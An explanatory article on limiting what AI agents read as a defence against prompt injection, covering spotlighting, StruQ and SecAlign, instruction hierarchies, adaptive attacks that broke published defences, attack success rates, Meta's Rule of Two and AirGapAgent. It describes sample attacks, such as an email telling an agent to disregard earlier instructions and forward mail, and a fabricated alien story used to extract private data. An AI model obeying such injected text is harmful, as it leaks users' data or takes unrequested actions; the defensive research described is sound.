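# Limiting and isolating what an AI agent reads as a defence against prompt injection

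## How outside text reaches an AI agent and can take control of it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can search a mailbox, open a web page or pay a bill as well as write text. Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from strangers. Anyone can send an email to the mailbox or leave a comment on the web page, and if that text contains an instruction, the model may carry it out as though the user had asked. Since 2022, this attack has been called prompt injection, which means putting text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through data that the agent fetches. Indirect attacks are the main worry for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

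Developers can defend against prompt injection in two broad ways. They can try to stop the model from following injected instructions, either by training it to ignore them or by running a detector over everything it reads. Or they can assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and design the system around it so that little harm results. Defences of this second kind fix in advance which data the agent may read, in what form the data reaches the model, and what the agent may do afterwards. They usually make the agent somewhat less useful.

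### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user asking an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails comes from an outsider and contains a line telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the outsider's address.

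The developer writes a system message in advance, setting out the agent's job and general rules. The user's request follows as a user message. The program that runs the agent sends both to the model, along with a description of the available tools and the parameters each one takes. The model can reply with text for the user or with a request to call a tool. Both are sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but a tool request has a fixed structure that the program can recognise. Here the model outputs a request to call the tool that reads the mailbox, and the program records it as an assistant message. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. The program either runs the tool or blocks the request, and many defences operate after the request is made and before the tool runs.

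The emails come back as a tool message, which the program appends to the history. It then joins the whole history (system message, user message, tool request, tool result) into one string and feeds it to the model again. That string is the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The cycle repeats until the model outputs text instead of a tool request. If nothing goes wrong, the model outputs one more tool request, to send the summary to the manager, and then a message telling the user that the task is finished. The model and the surrounding code, which together determine which tool comes next, are called the planner.

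A little notation shows where the danger lies. Let *h*ₜ be the history at turn *t*, let *a*ₜ = *M*(*h*ₜ) be the tool request that the model *M* produces from it, and let *r*ₜ be the result. The next history is the old one with both pieces added:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *r*ₜ

The outsider's email is in *r*₁, so it is also in *h*₂ and every later history. This makes it an input to every later request. The email stays in the history even when the user moves on to an unrelated task, unless something clears it.

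### Why the model has no dependable boundary between instructions and data

Developers intend message roles to act as a security boundary. The program marks each role with special tokens, and model makers train their models to give a tool message less authority than a user message. Extra delimiters around outside text, or a channel that the model has learned to treat as data, can make attacks harder. But the marks are still part of the same string as the text they mark. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts this with ordinary programs, which have separate interfaces for separate kinds of input.

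In a conventional model, the difficulty starts at the first layer, which turns each token into a vector called an embedding. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, a token gets the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the word "send" looks identical in the user's request and in an outsider's email. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to follow the word as an instruction or treat it as data. An earlier study by Zverev and others tested how well models do this by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model that separates the two would carry out the extra instruction only when it was in the instruction part, but none of the tested models did so reliably. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker more by how the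 text sounds than by its role tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language of database commands. Suppose a web form has a surname field, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by their own command can end the surname early and make the database run the rest. This is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The program first gives the database a command with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank. The database can then treat that text only as a surname. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses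 Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that fixing the structure worked after attempts to recognise malicious queries had failed.

An agent's prompt is in a sense already a template, with the instructions written first and a blank filled in later with emails. But the model doesn't settle the template's structure before the emails arrive, as a database does with a parameterised query. It receives the finished string and predicts the next token from all of it, and natural language has no grammar that would let a parser separate commands from content. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to think of the model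 as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. He advises designers to rely more on fixed rules, outside the model, that limit what the system can do.

Even a perfect boundary would leave a problem, because users sometimes want an agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. This task is data-dependent, which means nobody can know the correct sequence of actions until the agent has read the data. An agent that never let the list influence its actions could not do the task, although it would be safe from anything a stranger had added to the list.

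Models have nonetheless become much better at resisting injections. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Those attacks were fixed beforehand, but Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models for practice. With 200 attempts at each scenario, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. Detectors that inspect tool results reduced that number to 18.

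Anthropic reasonably calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk detection with each failed attempt. But the company also notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At that scale, even the 0.1% success rate that Fable 5.1 showed on single attempts at the fixed benchmark would mean about one hijacked agent per mailing. That may be tolerable for an agent that summarises newsletters, but it probably isn't for one with access to a company's bank account, which is the reason for limits that hold even when the model follows an injected instruction.

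### What the attacker controls and wants

Narisetty and colleagues remark that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about what the attacker can do. In the usual threat model, the developer and the user are trusted, as are the system message, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and the attacker has not tampered with the model's weights. Any text that someone else could have written or altered is untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, the output of other agents and notes the agent saved earlier. The attacker controls at least one of these channels. In stricter versions, the attacker also knows the system's design, including its defences, and tailors the injection to them, which is called an adaptive attack. Even then, the attacker cannot change the code that enforces the defence.

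According to Costa and colleagues, an attacker cannot see the exchanges between the program and the model, but can see the effects of some tool calls. Fetching a web page, for instance, can show up in the site's traffic statistics, so a tool that appears only to read may also send information out.

Treating the user's request as trusted is a simplification, because the user may paste a stranger's text into it. A system that tracks the origin of data will then wrongly record that text as coming from the user.

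An attacker may want the agent to take a wrong action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, or may want private data, as the outsider in the mailbox example does. Misleading text may also be enough. The email could tell the model to report that the project is on schedule, and the manager would then receive a false summary from the right sender, through the tool call that the user requested. Research has concentrated on hijacked behaviour. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 covered attacks on integrity (making the system do or output the wrong thing), four on confidentiality and two on availability (slowing the agent down or stopping it).

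### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can restrict which data enters the context window. If the agent may read only messages from colleagues, an outsider's email never reaches the model and can't cause a leak or a false summary. However, this filter doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account, and it also blocks legitimate messages, such as a progress report from an outside contractor. The designer can also withhold private data, such as the rest of the mailbox, so that an attacker has less to steal.

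A system can also restrict the form in which data reaches the planner. A quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, could go through the emails and give the planner only a yes or no, a number, or one item from a list. A yes-or-no answer to "is the project on schedule?" cannot carry an instruction to forward mail, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong. Alternatively, the program can store the emails in variables, which the planner passes to tools by name without seeing the text. Some systems also label each piece of data to record whether it is trusted and who may read it. A planner that cannot see the text cannot respond to it, which is most limiting in tasks where the next step depends on what the text says.

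Once untrusted text enters a context window, the context is tainted, and decisions made from it no longer count as trusted. From then on, code outside the model can refuse any consequential action, meaning any tool call that changes something or sends data out. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, the rule forbids the email the user asked for, since the outsider has no right to send mail from the user's account. A workable system needs an exception, for example one message to the manager's address, which the program fixes before the agent reads anything. With the address fixed, the forwarded email is still blocked, but the untrusted text can still change what the summary says.

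### Measuring attacks and usefulness with AgentDojo

Most of the figures researchers quote for such defences come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is built from four simulated applications. Each application has a set of user tasks and a set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same application.

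| Application | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs of user and injection tasks by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). A user task might be to pay the bill in a certain file, and an injection task to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark inserts the attack at placeholders in the simulated data, in places where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the state of the application to see, for example, whether the money moved or a message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided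 using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

This produces two measures. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, and researchers report it both with and without an attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects. Neither measure means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero. A weak model can also look secure because it fails at the attacker's task, and in the 2024 tests the more capable models were easier to attack.

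Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple tool filter. Before the agent read any outside data, the model had to choose the tools that the task required, and it lost access to the others. The filter lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, to 7.5%. It worked because many of the user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending. It fails when the agent cannot choose its tools in advance, or when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the pairs of user task and attack. The mailbox request has this second problem because the agent must be able to read and send mail. Stricter isolation also would not help against a hotel listing whose hidden text merely persuades the model to recommend that hotel.

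AgentDojo scores should also be read with caution, because researchers usually run the benchmark with a fixed set of attacks that predate the defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve earlier defences, mostly filters and specially trained models. Most had reported attack success near zero, but attacks adapted to these defences later broke most of them more than 90% of the time. It is less certain whether limits enforced in code would hold up better, though the early evidence is encouraging. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, and found that it cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used only one small model and one hand-written attack template, so this evidence is limited.

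Utility scores can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues argue that the user's request in existing benchmarks mostly spells out the whole task, so a defence that blocks everything the agent would read while working loses little utility. The same defence could lose much more on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds.

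## Marking untrusted text inside the prompt

The mildest constraint is to include the outsider's email in the context window but mark it off from the instructions. The planner still reads the whole email, so it can still carry out data-dependent tasks. The developer hopes that marking where the email begins and ends will make the model less likely to obey instructions inside it.

### Spotlighting

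Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways of changing outside text before it reaches the model. With each, the developer also explains the change in the system message and tells the model never to follow instructions in the marked text. An email containing the words "Send the top email" would change as follows:

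| Method | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No marking | `Send the top email` |
| Delimiters around the text | `<<Send the top email>>` |
| Marks between the words (datamarking) | `Send^the^top^email` |
| Encoding (here base64) | `U2VuZCB0aGUgdG9wIGVtYWls` |

Delimiters are the weakest of the three methods, because an attacker who learns the closing symbol can type it into the email so that the rest of the message appears to be outside the marked area. Datamarking puts a marker next to every word to show where the text came from. The program can use a character that normal text never contains as the marker, and remove any copies of it from the email beforehand. Encoding rewrites the whole email in a standard code that large models can read without a separate decoding step, so an injected command no longer looks like a sentence.

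To test these methods, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a hidden command to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a common model at the time, followed the command in roughly half of its summaries. Asking it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero.

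Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks because it decoded the text inaccurately, while GPT-4 mostly handled it. This problem has probably shrunk as models have improved. A bigger limitation is that the experiments involved no tools and tested whether an injection could make the model print a keyword, which is very different from persuading an agent to send money.

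It is also unclear why the marks work. Hines and colleagues intended them as a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google tried a variant on its Gemini models, inserting a marker every eight characters into each email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the marker worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected command, which made the model less likely to recognise it as a command, though the model could still summarise the email reasonably well. If this explanation is right, the protection depends on how the command splits into tokens, and Google expected it to be weaker in some languages.

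### Models trained on a separate data slot

Spotlighting works with any model because it changes only the prompt. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) also changes the model, to give language models an equivalent of the parameterised query, in which a program passes the instruction and the data as two separate inputs.

The front end, one of StruQ's two parts, is ordinary code that joins the instruction and the data with delimiters made from reserved tokens. It deletes anything in the data that could turn into one of those tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the text on either side into another. As a result, an email cannot contain a forged delimiter. On an undefended Llama model, an injection that copied the real delimiters succeeded 96% of the time.

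The front end only guarantees that the boundary is genuine, and the model still has to learn to respect it. Chen and colleagues started from a standard training set in which each example has an instruction *p*, some data *d* and a correct response *r*. They left half of the examples alone. For a quarter, they took the instruction and data from another example, *p*′ and *d*′, and attached them to the end of the data:

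(*p*, *d*, *r*) → (*p*, *d* + *p*′ + *d*′, *r*)

The correct response was still *r*, so the model learned to answer the instruction in the proper slot and ignore the stray one. The remaining quarter worked the same way, but with a fake response and imitation delimiters before the stray instruction. Examples without data stayed unchanged.

After this training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either of the two models Chen and colleagues tested. The quality of the models' answers barely changed. In comparisons with a reference model, the Llama model's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6%, and the Mistral model's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. However, attacks that a computer had optimised for each prompt succeeded much more often. The strongest kind worked against the trained Llama model 58% of the time, down from 97% before training. Chen and colleagues said that StruQ was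 not yet fully secure.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the reserved delimiters and the filter but trains the model differently. StruQ trains the model only on the right answer to a prompt containing an injection. SecAlign adds the answer an attacker would want, and uses direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the right answer relative to it. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), this teaches the model to prefer instructions from trusted sources over those from untrusted ones. SecAlign cut the success rate of optimised attacks to less than a quarter of StruQ's. Meta SecAlign, a 2025 model, extended the approach to agents and had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo.

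These systems are closer to a parameterised query than spotlighting is, but the model still computes its next token from both slots, and only its training discourages it from following instructions in the data.

### Placement by message role

Developers who use a commercial model usually cannot retrain it, but they can choose which message the outside text goes into. OpenAI's guide *Safety in building agents* warns against putting untrusted text in developer messages, which hold the developer's standing instructions and which OpenAI's models prioritize over user messages. This mistake is easy to make with a template. If a developer message says "You are helping with the following complaint" and the program pastes the complaint after it, whoever wrote the complaint gets the developer's authority.

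OpenAI recommends passing such text through user messages instead. This gives the text less authority, but the model may still follow instructions in it. The real user also gives instructions through user messages, so those in a pasted complaint can have roughly the same authority as the user's own. Tool messages have even less authority and are the natural place for text that the agent fetches itself.

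Ranks like these depend on training, as StruQ's delimiters do. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. Chen and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of StruQ. OpenAI first used it in GPT-4o mini. Narisetty and colleagues cite later tests in which existing attacks succeeded against that model about 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a speaker more by style than by role tag, which may help explain these results.

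Besides placement, OpenAI's guide advises developers to pass only fixed fields between workflow steps and to have a person approve tool calls. It notes that some risk remains even with isolation and fixed fields.

### What happened when attackers adapted

By 2025, many published defences had attack success rates near zero. Nearly all of those figures came from fixed sets of attacks, or from automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Even without adapted attacks, some success rates rose sharply when the tests changed. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested StruQ and SecAlign on a wider variety of user tasks and injected instructions. An existing optimised attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ on both of its benchmarks, and 72% of the time against SecAlign on one of them. In earlier tests, the same kind of attack had succeeded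 4% of the time against StruQ and never against SecAlign.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then carried out the adaptive tests that broke most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the results show how far the rates moved:

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
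| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Three of the four detectors, separate models that screen text for injections, failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%. For defences that change the prompt, they saw no measurable difference between the attacks that succeeded with the defence and those that succeeded without it.

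They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario. The human attackers succeeded 265 times against spotlighting alone.

A few of the twelve defences were designed to stop users from extracting harmful content, which is a different problem from prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. A defence that fails against a determined specialist may still stop a careless spammer, and they make this point about detectors. But the study shows that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

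### Repeated attempts and current models

An attacker who fails once can often try again, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reported the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rivals including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

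If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within a hundred. The real curve flattens well before that, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. An average rate can therefore hide a few tasks where the agent is almost defenceless and others where it is very hard to fool.

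Newer models do much better. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses a more recent Gray Swan benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

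Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competitions behind this benchmark in a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI security institutes. The closest rival was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may have extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also says that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

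Resistance to prompt injection varies with what the agent is doing. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The gap was larger for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

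The newest results also show the limits of fixed tests. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. The Fable 5.1 system card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model.

The ranking of models on a fixed benchmark of known attacks can reverse against an attacker that learns. Anthropic reports results for several Claude models against Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on earlier models. Against Fable 5.1, the best model on the fixed benchmark, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and broke only seven scenarios.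 One possible reason is that Anthropic's safety filters sometimes hand a request to an older model, which the attacker may have been better prepared to fool.

### Whether a low probability is enough

Marking and training have practical advantages over stricter defences. Datamarking takes a few lines of code, and StruQ's training left the quality of answers almost unchanged. Because the planner still sees the text, an agent can work through a to-do list or follow the instructions in a project's setup file, which stricter defences may prevent. Wang and colleagues found that defences which control an agent's actions could triple its running costs, or refuse so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Models' own resistance has also improved quickly. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and suggested that Anthropic might have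 solved the problem for browser agents.

Narisetty and colleagues object that this kind of progress reduces the number of incidents without setting a limit on them. A limit would have to hold for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and no test can establish that. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The browser result illustrates the problem, since Anthropic says in the later Fable 5.1 system card that browser attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when its additional safeguards are off.

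Much of the disagreement is about how many useful attempts a real attacker gets. The risk of detection limits someone who sends a hundred emails to the same mailbox, but it matters less to someone who practises on their own copy of a popular agent and sends only the version that worked. Gray Swan's automated attacker similarly trained on older models and then broke newer ones, although it had the advantage of practising on the same scenarios.

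Marking can make attacks succeed less often, but it doesn't reduce the most damage a successful attack could do. This matters most for an agent that can make payments. Marking is still worth using with such an agent because it takes little effort and stops many crude attacks, but it is a poor reason to give the agent more access.

Anthropic also does not rely on the model's resistance alone. In Claude Code, its coding agent, detectors inspect the results that tools return, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to get past both. But both are learned models, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several detectors used together. A classifier that judges actions may be harder to mislead than one that judges text, but its protection is still only probabilistic. Keeping information away from the agent gives a firmer guarantee,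 since an agent that never received the user's medical records cannot leak them, even if it follows malicious instructions in an email.

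## Withholding private data: AirGapAgent

Simon Willison argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that data theft becomes possible when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of these three capabilities stops the theft. If no text from strangers reaches the agent, an attacker can't give it the malicious order. If the agent holds no private data, it has nothing worth stealing. If it can't send anything out, the data it collects can't reach the attacker. The mailbox agent gets all three capabilities from a single account, which holds both private messages and messages from strangers and lets the agent send mail.

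It is hard to block every route by which an agent could leak data, since even a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks can carry stolen data. In almost all the real cases Willison lists, which include products from Microsoft, Google and Slack, the vendor fixed the problem promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send the data out. But vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers. Even a single connector can supply all three capabilities. One for GitHub, the code-hosting site, let an agent read public bug reports that anyone could file, read private code, and open pull requests (proposed changes) that exposed that code.

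### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant:

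| Property removed | What the email assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read mail from trusted senders only, and reply freely |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Read and send anything, but only in a test environment |
| Changing state or communicating | Read the whole mailbox, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta borrowed the rule's name from the developers of the Chromium browser. Since 2019, their guidelines have allowed code that handles untrustworthy input to use an unsafe programming language or have high privileges, but not both (Willison, *Chromium Docs*, 2025).

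The main addition to the trifecta is changing state, which covers attacks that do damage without any data leaving. Willison welcomed this in a post from his series *Prompt injection* (2025), but then objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

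Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule stricter than it first appears. An agent that can make payments already has two properties, because it has access to a sensitive system and can change its state, so it may not read any untrusted text unless somebody supervises it. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as background tasks where stopping for approval defeats the purpose, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without checking it.

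### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

Most personal assistants need some private data, but most tasks require only a little of it. To book a restaurant table, an assistant may need to know the user's name, phone number and peanut allergy, but the user's medications are irrelevant. Data-protection law includes the principle of data minimisation, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) summarises as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires.

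*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) limits what an agent reads when it talks to outsiders, such as a restaurant, on the user's behalf. The agent draws on a vault of user data, stored as pairs such as "dietary restrictions: peanut allergy". In the simplest design, the model receives the whole vault in its system message, along with an instruction to share only what suits the task. The restaurant's messages then enter the same context window.

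A dishonest restaurant can exploit this by misrepresenting the situation to the model. In one example, the restaurant claims that invading aliens will attack Earth unless the user reveals everything, and asks for the user's age. The model reasons that an age is a small concession to save the planet, and reveals it. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking. They consider it harder to prevent than the theft of a password that the model must never reveal, because the agent should share the same data in some real situations. A doctor's office needs to know the user's medications, for example, so an attacker only has to invent a convincing reason to ask for them.

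AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's task and the vault before any outside party has sent a message. It goes through the fields one by one, decides whether the user should reveal each one for this task, and copies out the permitted data. The second model conducts the conversation and receives only that copy. If *t* is the task, *U* the vault and *q* the outsider's question, the two steps are:

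*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*)

answer = *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*ₘᵢₙ)

Both models also follow a general privacy instruction from the user. The first line does not include *q*, so no message from the restaurant can influence what the minimiser *M* chooses, though *M* may still choose badly. Even if the conversing model *A* believes the whole story about the aliens, it has nothing to reveal beyond *U*ₘᵢₙ.

This depends on the vault being trustworthy. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume it is, and they test short profile fields. They also say that a vault could in principle contain emails and documents. Strangers write some of these, so a minimiser that reads them to decide what to release would be reading untrusted text, and an attacker could use an email to try to influence the selection.

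### How much the minimiser protected

Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, generated 20 fictional people with 26 data fields each, covering basic details, health and lifestyle. The eight tasks included booking a table, answering a doctor's questions before an appointment and arranging a job interview. Gemini Ultra also labelled each field as appropriate or inappropriate to share in each task, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. The labels for half of the fields differed between the restaurant booking and the doctor's appointment. Six fields, including the user's address and religious beliefs, were labelled inappropriate for every task.

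An outside party then asked for one field at a time, either plainly or with a hijacking story written by Gemini. Protection is the share of inappropriate requests for which the private data stayed hidden. Utility here is the share of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly, not the share of whole tasks completed. The table gives results for the 20 fields and six tasks where the right decision was clearest. The agent chose from four possible answers, including a refusal.

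| Model | Minimiser | Utility, plain questions | Protection, plain questions | Protection, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | No | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra | Yes | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | No | 74.1% | 95.7% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Pro | Yes | 65.5% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | No | 87.1% | 88.9% | 34.8% |
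| Mistral Large | Yes | 83.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

Without the minimiser, a single hijacking question extracted more than half of the private data from every model. With it, the attack had little effect on Gemini Ultra and a moderate effect on the others. Gemini Ultra had an advantage because it had also produced the labels that defined a correct decision. Across all 26 fields and eight tasks, Gemini Ultra's protection under attack was 93.2% with the minimiser and 33.1% without it.

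The loss of utility compounds across the questions on a form. If an agent correctly answers each question it ought to answer 88.7% of the time, and its errors are independent, it would complete a medical form with ten such questions only about 30% of the time. Errors probably cluster on ambiguous fields, so the real figure may be higher, but many forms would still be incomplete.

Protection was lower when the agent answered in its own words, at 84.2% under attack. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which gave credit only for a refusal. The minimiser withheld information about pets every time it should have, yet the agent scored only 30% on those questions, presumably because it often guessed. A more useful measure is the share of inappropriate items that never reached the conversing model, which averaged 90%. A cleverer attack could extract more of the remaining 10%, but it could get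 the other 90% only by inferring it from other data, such as the user's name from an email address.

### Who decides what a task needs

AirGapAgent moves the difficult judgement about which data to share to a safer place, but a model still has to make it. Some judgements were odd, such as Gemini Ultra labelling holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview because an employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts. The minimiser also released some fields far too readily, withholding the user's age in only half the cases where it was irrelevant.

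The user's wording also affects how much private data is protected. When Bagdasarian and colleagues told the agent only the general area of the task, such as health care, the share of inappropriate items that the minimiser withheld fell from 90% to 57%. Protection fell from 97% to 69%, even without an attack. Someone who types "sort out my health stuff" would get much weaker protection than someone who names the appointment.

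Later research suggests that the difficulty is general. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) used a search procedure to find the least revealing version of a prompt that still produced a good answer. GPT-5 could work with 85.7% redaction. But when models had to predict the minimum directly, they tended to share too much. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open problem how to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires.

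A specialised model might do this job better than a general one. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier to read a description of an office task and predict which of 15 permissions it required, such as reading a database or sending external email. The agent then received only those permissions, up to a fixed maximum for its department. Compared with giving the agent all 15 permissions, the department maximum alone removed 27.9% of unneeded access, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Noyan gave more weight to dangerous permissions when calculating these percentages.

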